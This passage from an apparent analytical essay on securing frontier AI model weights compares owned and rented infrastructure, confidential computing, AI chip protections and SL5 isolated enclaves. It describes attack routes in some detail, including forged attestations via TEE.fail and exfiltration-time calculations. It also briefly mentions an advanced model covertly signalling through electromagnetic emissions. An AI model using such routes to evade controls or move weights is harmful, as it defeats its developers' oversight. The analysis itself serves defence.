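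Broader changes are harder to judge. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider giving new cloud features a lower priority until security had improved substantially. Microsoft has a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Rob Joyce (2024) wrote that he had seen the company make a significant effort to replace outdated technology and strengthen basic security. Joyce served on the Board and formerly directed cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), so his opinion carries weight. But he wrote only a few months after the second disclosure, too early to know whether the company had become harder to break into.

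### Google and the same attackers

Google's experience is a good reply to the argument from breadth. In 2009, Google was one of more than two dozen companies targeted in Operation Aurora, an espionage campaign from China. According to RAND, the attackers got in through targeted phishing, meaning deceptive messages written for particular people. Google reported that the attackers stole intellectual property and got into selected Gmail accounts.

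The Aurora attackers were interested in the same kind of weakness that later caused trouble for Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board says they wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it and how the companies managed their keys. Google's threat analysts later linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora and to the 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which thieves took secret keys used to generate login codes for tens of millions of users.

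Google and Microsoft are a more useful comparison than most because the attacker is at least partly the same. Both run consumer email, business accounts and a public cloud, yet the Board found that every major cloud provider except Microsoft had worked to address this threat in the design of its systems. If Google could do so while selling all these products, breadth does not have to leave a company exposed. Money probably doesn't explain the difference either, since Microsoft could have afforded the same work.

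However, Google had suffered a serious breach before the period the Board was describing, so its case does not show that integrated firms protect themselves in time. A company that loses its weights in a first attack gains little from a better design afterwards. The Board was examining cloud account security, and a company that excels at it might still guard its weights poorly. A long period without a public breach would not prove much either. RAND warns that the public learns about only some attacks, and that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

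Integrated firms can deal with their breadth more directly by separating the machines that hold weights from the rest of the company. They can give those machines their own accounts, keys and administrators, and make them reject tokens from elsewhere in the firm. RAND already asks for dedicated devices for weights at SL3. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by prohibiting any connection between the model development network and outside networks. Under that rule, an attacker with a forged email token would have no direct network route to the weights.

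An integrated firm's systems are hard to keep separate. Microsoft's consumer and business logins were supposed to be separate, but Microsoft connected them after customers asked it to. An integrated firm will receive many similar requests as it connects more products to the same model and accounts, and its security team needs the authority to refuse them. A developer that rents its computing and has one main product should get fewer such requests, though its cloud provider may get many.

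### One supplier or several

A firm that uses its own technology throughout can also repeat the same flaw in many places. Security specialists call this a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Microsoft's 2023 breach partly fits this pattern, because both Microsoft and its partners built applications with the programming tools that failed to tell the two kinds of key apart, so the same mistake could appear in many products.

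In control SR-3(1), the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for organisations to use several suppliers where feasible, particularly for critical components, so that no single supplier becomes a point of failure. Where the market offers too few suppliers, organisations should reduce the risk in other ways. NIST explains that a varied supply base makes it harder for an adversary to find and target the supply chain, and limits the damage if one supplier fails.

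The draft is stricter about encryptors, the devices that encrypt data before it leaves a building. Every network link between SL5 sites must pass through at least two of them in a row, made by different companies. This follows the NSA's "Rule of Two". If one encryptor has a flaw, the other still protects the data. If each device had a 2 percent chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance that both fail would be 0.04 percent. Two devices from the same company could share a flaw, which might keep the risk close to 2 percent.

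Using more than one supplier increases the risk of theft when an attacker can choose which one to attack, because the thief needs only one copy of the weights. If a developer runs the same model on chips from two companies, and each kind of chip has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing the weights, the total risk rises to about 4 percent. A second supplier does help protect the weights when the two suppliers' defenses are layered so that a thief must get past both.

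The main benefit of having several chip suppliers is therefore that the developer can keep working if one fails. The draft recommends choosing components that are available from more than one supplier. This can help security indirectly, because if researchers discover a serious flaw in one kind of chip, a developer with another kind can move its model and switch off the affected machines. A firm that depends entirely on its own chips would have to stop its service or run the model on flawed hardware, and it would face strong commercial pressure to keep running.

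More suppliers also mean more work. NIST cautions that variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and insecure settings. A small security team might protect one kind of chip well but struggle with three. Even the rule about encryptors may not be enough at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether several encryptors in a row can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states.

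Using two encryptors in series may satisfy both the call for variety and RAND's strict limits on suppliers at SL5, which seem to conflict. An integrated firm can put its own device first and an outside company's second, so the outside device receives only data the firm has already encrypted. The outside company then adds protection without the firm having to trust it with the weights. A renting developer can do the same with two outside companies if its landlord lets it install the equipment and control the keys.

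## The case that isolation and proof matter more than ownership

Confidential computing aims to protect model weights from whoever operates the machine, much as encryption protects data from whoever operates a network link. If the hardware keeps the operator from reading the weights and can prove to the developer which software is running, a developer that rents machines no longer has to trust the provider with its weights. A developer that owns its machines no longer has to trust its own administrators. How well the hardware does these two things would then matter more than who owns it.

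Both earlier arguments are much weaker if this works. Removing an outside cloud company does little for security if its staff could not read the weights anyway. Having many products is also less dangerous if an attacker who gets from the email service to the AI servers finds only encrypted data there.

### Why running a model exposes its weights

Companies routinely encrypt stored files and data in transit. Encrypting a model while it runs is harder, because the chip needs the actual numbers to do its calculations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, is not yet mature enough for AI models. The weights therefore have to be unencrypted somewhere in the machine, and on an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read them.

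Confidential computing confines this readable copy to a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware blocks the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading the area's memory. It disables the debugging tools that programmers normally use to inspect a running program. It also produces an attestation, a signed record of the software running there.

The paper describes a system for a developer, a user and a hosting company that do not trust one another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control everything outside the protected area, including the network, the stored files and the host computer. This assumption covers a dishonest hosting company, an honest one whose systems have been hacked, and a corrupt administrator at the developer.

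### From encrypted file to answer

For one model, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. It keeps the decryption key in a key management service, a separate system that releases or uses keys only under set rules.
2. The host computer starts a small program, the loader, inside the protected area. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this program and of the software beneath it.
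3. The protected area creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key and the fingerprint into an attestation and signs it.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version that the developer approved. If they don't match, it refuses to release the key.
5. If they match, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host passes the message along but can't read it, because the private key never leaves the protected area.
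6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts the model.
7. Users' requests arrive encrypted, and the answers leave encrypted. In the strictest version, only the user and the protected area can read them.

Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes nearly the same sequence for the company's own chips. In that design, the attestation checker can pass evidence about a chip to a service run by the chip's maker, such as Nvidia or Intel. A developer that no longer has to trust the data center's owner must therefore still trust the chip makers to build the protection properly and guard its keys.

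Attestation also shows only which program is running. If the approved loader has a flaw that leaks the weights, the attestation will still be valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the loader's source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical program. Otherwise the company that compiles the loader could add a hidden function that isn't in the published code. The key service must also reject old loaders that the developer withdrew because of a flaw, or an attacker can start one and use the flaw to get the weights.

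### Who controls the key

A developer that rents its computing can follow all seven steps and still depend on the cloud provider if the provider runs the key service. Keeping the key in that service is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. An attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could do the same by editing one access policy, without breaking into the protected area.

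The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company. Then the cloud company hosting the weights can't change the rules, but the developer has to build a secure key service, connect it over an outside network and check attestations correctly. The third option is to create and keep the key inside the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this is effectively necessary to meet RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5. It is difficult with some current products because their protected areas have no permanent storage, so the developer might have to keep one running all the time to avoid losing the key.

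An integrated firm faces the same choice. If its cloud administrators can edit the rules of its key service, they can give themselves the weights, even if the firm owns the data centre. The firm gets the full benefit of confidential computing only if it limits its own power over the key. Either kind of developer can also follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's suggestion to keep the key service for especially risky models offline and connect it only when a machine has to load the weights.

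The tools for this are still at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine meets the developer's conditions. OPAQUE says it has run the system on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. But its public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 public tests check the system's logic without verifying a real AI chip.

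### Two ways to protect an AI chip

The protected areas in ordinary processors do not automatically extend to AI chips, which are separate devices. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection to these chips.

In the first design, the AI chip has its own protected area. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them in its private memory and encrypts the results before sending them out. In the best version, only the AI chip holds the decryption key, and the host's processor passes along data it can't decrypt. In a weaker version, the processor decrypts the weights in its own protected area, then encrypts them again for the AI chip, so the weights are only as safe as the less secure of the two. Thiergart and colleagues consider Nvidia's Blackwell chips inadequate for SL5 because they rely on the host's processor in this way.

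The second design is for AI chips that lack such protection, or whose owners do not use it. It treats the chip as an extension of the processor's protected area. The hardware can allow only that area to communicate with the chip, or the operator can put a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside the area. Using a whole virtual machine is simpler but leaves more software where an attacker could find a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic admit that this design is "not airtight", because the weights travel from the processor to the AI chip unencrypted.

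Their paper does not cover the links between AI chips, a serious gap for frontier models too large for a single chip. Like RAND's secure inference data centre, the design covers only finished models, so it does not protect readable copies left over from training or made in careless backups. The developer can destroy these copies after encrypting the model, or train the model inside a protected area from the start so even its staff never have direct access to the weights. The paper leaves the design of such a training system to others.

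The paper's origins also matter. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so it has a commercial interest in making rented machines safe enough for its models. Pattern Labs sells security services to AI companies, and one of its staff, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, so the two documents are not fully independent. However, the integrated firms Apple, Google and Meta have also built services that use confidential computing, in their case to keep users' requests private from the companies themselves.

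### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

The main objection is that people with physical access to a server can defeat today's protections cheaply. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on an attack called TEE.fail, which came weeks after two related ones. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes carrying out the attack with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a similar set-up at about $170,000. The attack also required control of the server's operating system, but no specialised laboratory.

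Researchers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. On fully updated Intel machines, these included keys used to authenticate attestations, which let an attacker forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs outside any protected area, using a genuine attestation from a different computer. They did this without breaking the protection inside the Nvidia chip.

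Chuang and colleagues tested their attack on blockchain services and on software for running AI programs, not on a frontier model. But the attack also endangers weights, because in the fourth and fifth steps above, a key service that accepts a forged attestation will send the decryption key to a machine whose operator can read everything. Pogorelec points out that nobody can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has already extracted the key that made it.

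Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix. Intel has also indicated that a software update can't correct the underlying weakness in current processors. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect the problem to last for the foreseeable future and advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. This is a large concession for a tenant that adopted confidential computing to avoid having to trust its provider.

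Some attacks on confidential computing need no physical access. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack, as the first to defeat one of AMD's protections using software alone. It also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from a protected area. Chip makers can often repair such flaws or make them harder to exploit. AMD, for example, added a feature to its newest server processors to stop similar earlier software attacks. Chuang and colleagues got around that feature only because they had physical access to the hardware.

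### How much ground ownership regains

Even an amateur at SL1 on RAND's scale of attackers could afford the equipment for an attack like TEE.fail, so access limits the attack more than cost does. A data centre technician who also controls a server's software, or works with someone who does, would count as an SL3 insider and could carry it out. Who can touch the machines therefore still matters well below SL5.

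This case is weaker at SL4 and SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND wants the protected area at these levels to withstand physical attacks, but Intel and AMD do not promise this for their server processors. Confidential computing can add a layer of defence, but a developer can't rely on it to make a hostile data centre safe.

Confidential computing may reduce the number of people a developer has to trust. Suppose 200 administrators can control a group of servers remotely and 20 technicians have physical access to them. If each person has an independent 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one of them does is about 20 percent. Confidential computing that stopped all the administrators but none of the technicians would reduce it to about 2 percent. If an owner instead used better vetting to halve each person's risk, the total would be about 10 percent.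 Doing both would reduce it to about 1 percent.

These numbers are invented, and they favour confidential computing because most of the people in the example work remotely. With 20 administrators and 200 technicians, confidential computing would reduce the risk only from about 20 percent to about 18 percent, and better vetting would help more. The example also assumes that the protected area has no software flaws. It still shows that isolation can reduce risk even if every technician can defeat it with a physical attack.

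Owning a data centre does not by itself protect against forged attestations. If a key service accepts any genuine, up-to-date processor, an attacker can buy a server, extract a key from it and use that key to forge an attestation without going near the developer's data centre. The attacker would still need to get the encrypted weights and reach the key service. An integrated firm whose key service had this weakness would be as exposed as a tenant.

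A better defence is to release keys only to particular machines in known places. Chuang and colleagues describe two ways to do this: checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, and keeping a list of approved processors. Some blockchain services are adopting both. An integrated firm can make such a list from its own inventory. A tenant needs its provider to supply the list and keep it accurate, but the tenant can refuse to release the key to any machine not on the list.

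Physical attacks therefore make physical control important again, and ownership is one way to get it. But an owner's technicians can attack a machine just as a landlord's can, so the advantage depends on whether the owner supervises its technicians better than a landlord would.

### What SL3 requires from tenants

The protections that developers could adopt soonest depend less on special hardware. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders, covering 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a general NIST security catalogue and designed them for developers to introduce in stages within six to twelve months.

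Because the plan allows at most twelve months, it can hardly depend on a developer designing its own chips or building a large data centre, but it can depend on the cooperation of whoever already runs the building. The NIST catalogue allows an organisation to rely on a provider for some controls, such as guards and locked doors, while remaining responsible for the security of its own system.

The table applies this distinction to measures RAND has described for SL3 or for protecting weights more generally. Its division of work is inferred from who normally controls each system.

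| Measure | What a renting developer can do itself | What it needs from its landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt weights and restrict access by role | Set the rules and hold the keys | Nothing, if the keys stay outside the landlord's control |
| Use dedicated devices for weights | Keep all other work off them | Machines that no other customer shares |
| Reduce the attack surface | Remove unnecessary software, accounts and copies | Fewer ways into the cloud software |
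| Guard against insiders | Vet and monitor its own staff | Similar checks on administrators and technicians |
| Hold suppliers to its own standard | Check the companies it buys from | Evidence about the landlord's security and suppliers |
| Monitor purchased equipment | Monitor the devices it buys | Monitoring of cooling and other building equipment |

A renting developer can start on every row without owning a chip or a building. It is almost entirely responsible for the first row itself, and RAND puts encryption and role-based access at the top of a separate list of controls for model weights. The other rows require some help from the company it rents from. An owner can order those changes itself, so it may finish sooner, but an owner with many sites and old systems could have far more to change than a developer that rents a few dedicated buildings.

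The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes some security improvements as possible relatively quickly with coordinated effort. It describes the remaining gaps as requiring large investments in hardware, software, staff and buildings. RAND's timetable is still untested, because RAND published the SL3 controls on 25 August 2026 and no developer has yet had even the minimum six months to introduce them. A developer that rents its data centre might need more than twelve months if the owner refuses to let it check the technicians.

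## Whether firms that design their own chips protect weights better

AI chips hold a readable copy of the weights whenever a model runs, even in a well-guarded building. A firm that designs its own chips can decide how they protect that copy, while other firms have to choose from the chips on the market. So far, this freedom doesn't appear to have improved security in practice. Public evidence suggests that Nvidia's chips, which any developer can rent, protect weights better than Google's and Amazon's, though much of that evidence consists of the chipmakers' own claims.

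### What the SL5 draft asks of a chip

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues provides a list to compare the chips against. It asks for five protections:

- A root of trust, with secret keys that the manufacturer embeds and the host computer can't access.
- Memory that the host can't read. The chip has to control this protection itself. It must shut the host out before decrypting incoming data, and encrypt the results before letting the host back in.
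- Encrypted links between chips.
- Tamper protection for the parts that do the calculations as well as the part that holds the keys. A chip that detects tampering might erase its secrets.
- Signed code only. This covers the firmware and every small program that carries out a step of the calculation.

Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls its own memory and does not have to trust the host's processor. They leave open whether chips that meet the full list will be on sale in time for developers to use them.

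### Google's TPU and Private AI Compute

A Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a 2026 explainer by elsiejang1. That seems to contradict Google's launch a month later of Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs and is supposed to keep phone users' data private even from Google.

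Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the servers that receive and route requests have AMD processors with an ordinary trusted execution environment. The TPU machines instead use a "hardened TPU platform", which Google calls comparable to such an environment. Their root of trust is Titan, a security chip that Google designed. Google says that the TPU machines run only attested software, that administrators can't open a command line on them, and that it has hardened them against physical theft of data. Google checked the attestations against internal records that outsiders could not yet inspect. The platform protected a Google service, but it did not let cloud customers load an encrypted model onto a TPU and verify for themselves that Google could not read it.

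A later Google announcement supports the representative's account. The company presented the TPU 8tx in November 2026, and Google vice-president Mark Lohmeyer said in IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) that the TPU 8tx would bring hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs "for the first time". Private AI Compute was a real protection, but it had not given cloud customers this feature.

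Google hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review part of Private AI Compute, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), states that the 21 days they spent on the architecture included the TPU platform but not the AMD-based one. They concluded that users would be well protected against malicious insiders, and that user data could reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. An attacker would need to get past the TPU hardware, the system that stores keys or the central system that authorises software. Google manages each under separate procedures designed to stop any single insider.

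These findings are about users' data, so they are only indirect evidence about weights, but the same barriers should make it harder for an administrator to copy weights out of a running TPU.

The review also covered crash snapshots, which bear more directly on weights. When a program crashes, the system may save a snapshot of its memory, and a snapshot of a model server could contain weights. Google had switched these snapshots off and showed the consultants over a shared screen that a forced crash produced none. But Anderson and colleagues found two settings on the model server that enabled a remote version of the feature. Google replied that this version collects only information about the crash, not the memory itself. The consultants lacked the internal access to check this directly, and had to trust Google's tools and explanations on several such points.

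### What the TPU 8tx adds

Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the 8tx has the same silicon as the TPU 8t, a training chip Google announced in April 2026. The main security change is that the 8tx works with an AMD host processor instead of Axion, which Google designed.

According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's technology creates a protected area on the host and extends it to the TPUs. It checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says that weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that the hardware isolates them while the TPU runs. Google has not explained why it did not use its own Axion chips. TechRadar suggests that the already audited parts of Google's confidential computing run only on AMD and Intel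 processors, so using Axion would have required Google to qualify a new system before selling it.

This arrangement seems to have the weakness that Thiergart and colleagues criticise in Nvidia's Blackwell, because the TPU's protection depends on the host's processor. It may also be exposed to physical attacks like TEE.fail, which worked on current AMD server processors. Lohmeyer says that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres, and he argues that the 8tx makes it harder for those sites' operators to reach sensitive data. For a developer that has placed its weights at a customer's site, physical attacks matter most there.

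Nobody can test these claims independently until customers get the system. Google has not published important security details, and in mid-November 2026 the Google Cloud product page *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the 8tx as "Coming soon".

### Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs customers' programs on the Nitro System, the hardware and software that protect its servers. AWS says that nobody, including its most privileged staff, can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory. Staff can do maintenance only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

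NCC Group reviewed this design too, at the end of 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes an architecture review, commissioned by AWS, that focused on specific security claims. AWS quotes the consultants as finding "no gaps" in the design that would compromise those claims. This is good evidence that Amazon designed its servers to keep its own administrators out, but the review is now four years old, and a design review does not show that every server matches the design.

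Nitro limits what Amazon's staff can do to the host, whereas the SL5 draft assumes that an attacker already controls the host and calls for protections on the AI chip itself. elsiejang1 found no public documentation of memory encryption on Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS can check that a server is running trusted software before it decrypts the weights, but Nitro's protected areas have historically covered only the CPU. If an attacker broke into a Nitro host, it is unclear what would keep the weights on a Trainium chip secret.

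Microsoft's Maia and OpenAI's Jalapeño aren't yet evidence for either side of the argument, because it is not established which of the five protections they have. Jalapeño will be an interesting test because OpenAI could apply its own earlier advice to it. In May 2024, when it depended on other companies' chips, OpenAI called for trusted computing to extend "beyond the CPU host and into AI accelerators themselves", as elsiejang1 recounts.

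### Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin

In July 2023, Nvidia's H100 became the first GPU with confidential computing. It used access rules to keep the host out of its memory but did not encrypt the contents while the model ran. Some control information remained readable, the timing of memory transfers could leak information, and the feature did not work for large training runs. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt traffic between GPUs and have begun to address the problem with training.

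The comparison by elsiejang1 counts the lack of on-chip memory encryption against TPUs and Trainium, but Nvidia's H100 did not encrypt its running memory either. Nvidia's clearer advantage is that its GPU takes part in attestation, so a developer can check a particular chip before sending it weights.

Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell relies on the host's processor both to isolate its memory and to verify its code, and that its maker does not plan for physical attacks. TEE.fail shows why this combination is a problem, because a better GPU would not have helped if Nvidia's attestation check still trusted a compromised processor.

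VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's next system, Rubin, goes further by encrypting every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This would meet the requirement for encrypted links, but it would not show whether the GPU or the host controls access to the GPU's memory, or whether the chips resist tampering. VentureBeat is also cautious about how well the attestation will work in production.

The table compares the products with the SL5 list. Every row except the last is based on the makers' statements or on outsiders' reading of public documents. "Unclear" means this evidence is not enough to decide the point.

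| Requirement | TPU in Private AI Compute | TPU 8tx (unreleased) | Trainium with Nitro | Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Yes, based on Titan | Remote attestation of the whole system | Attestation of the server's software | Yes, with attestation by the GPU | Attestation claimed |
| Memory the host can't read | Administrators shut out; unclear on the chip | Yes, but relies on the AMD host | Staff shut out of the host; unclear on the chip | Yes, but relies on the host | Claimed; unclear whether the GPU controls it |
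| Encrypted links between chips | Between servers; unclear between TPUs | Data encrypted in transit; unclear between TPUs | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Tamper protection | Some hardening claimed | Unclear | Unclear | Physical attacks excluded | Unclear |
| Signed code only | Approved software only | Unclear | Software checked before weights are decrypted | Yes, but relies on the host | Unclear |
| Outside testing or review | NCC Group reviewed the platform's design | None known | NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design | TEE.fail got past Nvidia's attestation check | None known |

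No product clearly meets every requirement on the list, and tamper protection is the weakest item for every maker. The statement about the 8tx's attestation comes from Lohmeyer, as quoted in Infobae's *Google presentó un chip de IA que protege los datos confidenciales* (2026).

### Whether designing the chip puts a firm ahead

Nvidia, an independent vendor, shipped confidential computing for GPUs in 2023, more than three years before Google announced it for TPUs to cloud customers. Nvidia began the research around 2019 because a single customer asked for it, according to elsiejang1. In May 2024, two and a half years before Google's announcement, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, listed TPUs with confidential computing among the measures for its highest security level.

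Google had the advantages that should make ownership work, since its AI laboratory had put the requirement in writing and the same company designed the chip. Yet in October 2025 its representative said that more demand might get the feature onto the TPU's roadmap. Outside customers were part of the reason the 8tx finally arrived. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) reports that Google had until then designed its TPUs together with Google DeepMind, and was now hearing more from outside organisations about their needs, including specialised encryption.

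Customer pressure may explain this pattern. A company that puts its weights on another firm's machines wants proof that the host can't read them, and it can switch providers if it gets none. A firm that runs its own model on its own chips has no outside customer to satisfy, so it may feel little need for proof. Its own administrators are still a risk, but addressing that risk is easier to postpone than meeting a customer's demand.

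Apple, which has strict privacy requirements, is one such customer. In June 2026 Google Cloud (2026) announced that it would host part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for running AI on users' private data. Google Cloud names Intel processors, Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips and its own Titan chip for this service, but not its TPU. Apple may have chosen Nvidia's chips for other reasons, such as software or supply, so the choice does not prove that it judged the TPU less secure.

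Selling to many customers doesn't guarantee better protection either. AMD's Instinct GPUs have no protected area of their own, according to elsiejang1, and depend on one in the host's processor, much as the TPU 8tx does. The comparison therefore depends largely on Nvidia's record. Nvidia may lead because of its customers, but its large AI chip business and its head start of several years could also explain the lead.

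Product launch dates can also understate how well an integrated firm protects its own systems. Google built security features into its TPUs before it offered confidential computing to cloud customers. Its seventh-generation TPU has an on-chip root of trust and checks its software at startup, and Private AI Compute relied on security hardware that Google had extended to the TPU in the previous generation. If Google uses the same features for its most valuable weights, those weights may be better protected than one would infer from its products. But Anderson and colleagues reviewed a service for users' data, and no comparable public review covers the machines that hold Google's weights in general.

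The comparison is harder still because researchers have had much less opportunity to attack TPUs than AMD or Intel chips. They can buy a second-hand AMD or Intel server and test it for as long as they like, which is how they found many of the known flaws, but until recently TPUs stayed mostly in Google's own data centres. That restriction also hinders attackers, but it means that a short list of known flaws is weak evidence that a chip is secure. By relying on AMD's processor, Google gets technology that researchers have studied for years, along with the weaknesses they found.

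The 8tx also shows the limits of changing the host instead of the chip. Google says that a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, but that it can build a new system around an existing chip much faster. This let it add host-based protection without changing the chip. But a different host can't add protections to the chip itself, so a firm that wants everything on the SL5 list still has to design those protections into the chip.

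A developer can use a secure chip without having designed it. Google Cloud rents out Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing, and Oracle plans to offer TPUs. Anthropic runs its models on Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, and could keep its most sensitive weights on whichever protects them best. A firm that designs its own chips could also keep its most sensitive weights on Nvidia's if those were more secure, but it would lose some of the cost savings that led it to design its own.

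### The outside companies behind an in-house chip

The strongest security reason for a firm to design its own chips is that it doesn't have to trust other companies as much. Anderson and colleagues point out that the people who design and build an AI chip can add a hidden way to extract the data it processes. A developer that uses Nvidia's chips therefore has to trust Nvidia, and Anthropic has to trust Google when it runs Claude on TPUs. Google designs the TPU, so it can run Gemini on it without trusting another company's chip design to the same extent.

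However, Google does not design and build its chips alone. Tom's Hardware reports that MediaTek joined Broadcom as a design partner for the eighth-generation TPU, ending the exclusive role Broadcom had held since 2015. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips, which use HBM3E, a fast stacked memory made by specialist companies. AMD supplies the host processor for the 8tx. In its announcement, Google described Private AI Compute as running on "one seamless Google stack", but the service also relies on AMD's protected areas.

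The 8tx thus depends on at least five outside companies: two design partners, a chip manufacturer, a memory maker and AMD. Nvidia's customers depend on Nvidia, its manufacturer and its memory suppliers, which is not obviously a longer list. OpenAI developed its chip with Broadcom, so the chip also replaces dependence on Nvidia with dependence on another outside company, though OpenAI has more say over the result.

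A dishonest design partner or manufacturer could add a backdoor, while AMD could put the weights at risk even if it were honest, if an attacker extracted keys from its processors. The risk therefore depends less on the number of suppliers than on how much access each one has to the design or the keys, and whether anybody checks its work.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues recommends that developers screen outside designers who work on critical components. It also recommends inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, for example with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. An integrated firm should have an advantage in these inspections because it can compare a finished chip with its own design. To make the same comparison, Nvidia's customers would need details that Nvidia normally keeps secret.

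Large customers can sometimes get that kind of access without owning the design. TechRadar reports that Google's security experts have closely reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor, on which the 8tx's protection depends. Google is a customer of AMD here, like a developer that buys from Nvidia. A small developer would be much less likely to be allowed to inspect a chip maker's firmware.

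## Isolated clusters and who can build them

A well-designed chip can keep the weights from someone who controls the computer around it. In addition to such a chip, the SL5 draft calls for a network with no outside connection, a guarded building, and a limit on how fast data can leave. A thief who got past the chip's protections would still have to move terabytes out of the building. An owner can build such a site without a landlord's approval, but isolation cuts the connections to customers and other sites that a large integrated firm's business depends on.

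### A network inside a network

Thiergart and colleagues describe two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, can span several sites joined by encrypted links, including offices in cities such as San Francisco, but no part of it can connect to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers work on this network, and it also hosts models that need less protection.

The most sensitive weights stay in Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks inside the SL5 Network. An enclave contains only the machines that need direct access to the weights, such as those used to train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Each enclave must be within a "single physical facility", which on the narrowest reading means one building. A developer may have enclaves in several facilities but may not connect them directly.

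All code must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. This is a big change for researchers, who are used to trying an idea and seeing the result immediately. They can still work that way on the outer network. If the protected model designs experiments, those also run outside the enclave, on machines with few privileges.

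Data that exceeds the enclave's outbound bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives that staff carry between buildings. A stolen drive would be unreadable without the key, but the key is far smaller than the weights and so would be much easier to smuggle out. The draft therefore calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights or their keys.

The building must have no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling. People enter through mantraps, small spaces between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind an authorised person. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes where protected material lies in the open, or within 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from these areas.

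The shielded racks add a second barrier in case signals leak through the building's shielding. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could vary its hardware's electromagnetic emissions to send messages. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area must run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even when the traffic is encrypted. The US government's standard rules for secure rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic.

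### How long a copy takes to leave

The time needed to copy a file is *t* = 8*S*/*B*, where *S* is its size in bytes and *B* is the connection speed in bits per second. A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce this limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose a security team needs three hours to detect and stop an attacker. In that time, the attacker could send 13.5 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second, or more than six copies of the model, but less than a thousandth of one copy at 1 megabit a second.

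An attacker could shorten the 185 days by shrinking the file. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication (SP 800-239), note that AI data centres increasingly store numbers in 16 or even 8 bits. Rounding 16-bit weights to 8 bits would cut the time to about 93 days, though the stolen model might work less well. An attacker who controlled two enclaves with the same model could also halve the time by taking half of the file from each, so every additional site with a copy weakens security, whoever owns it.

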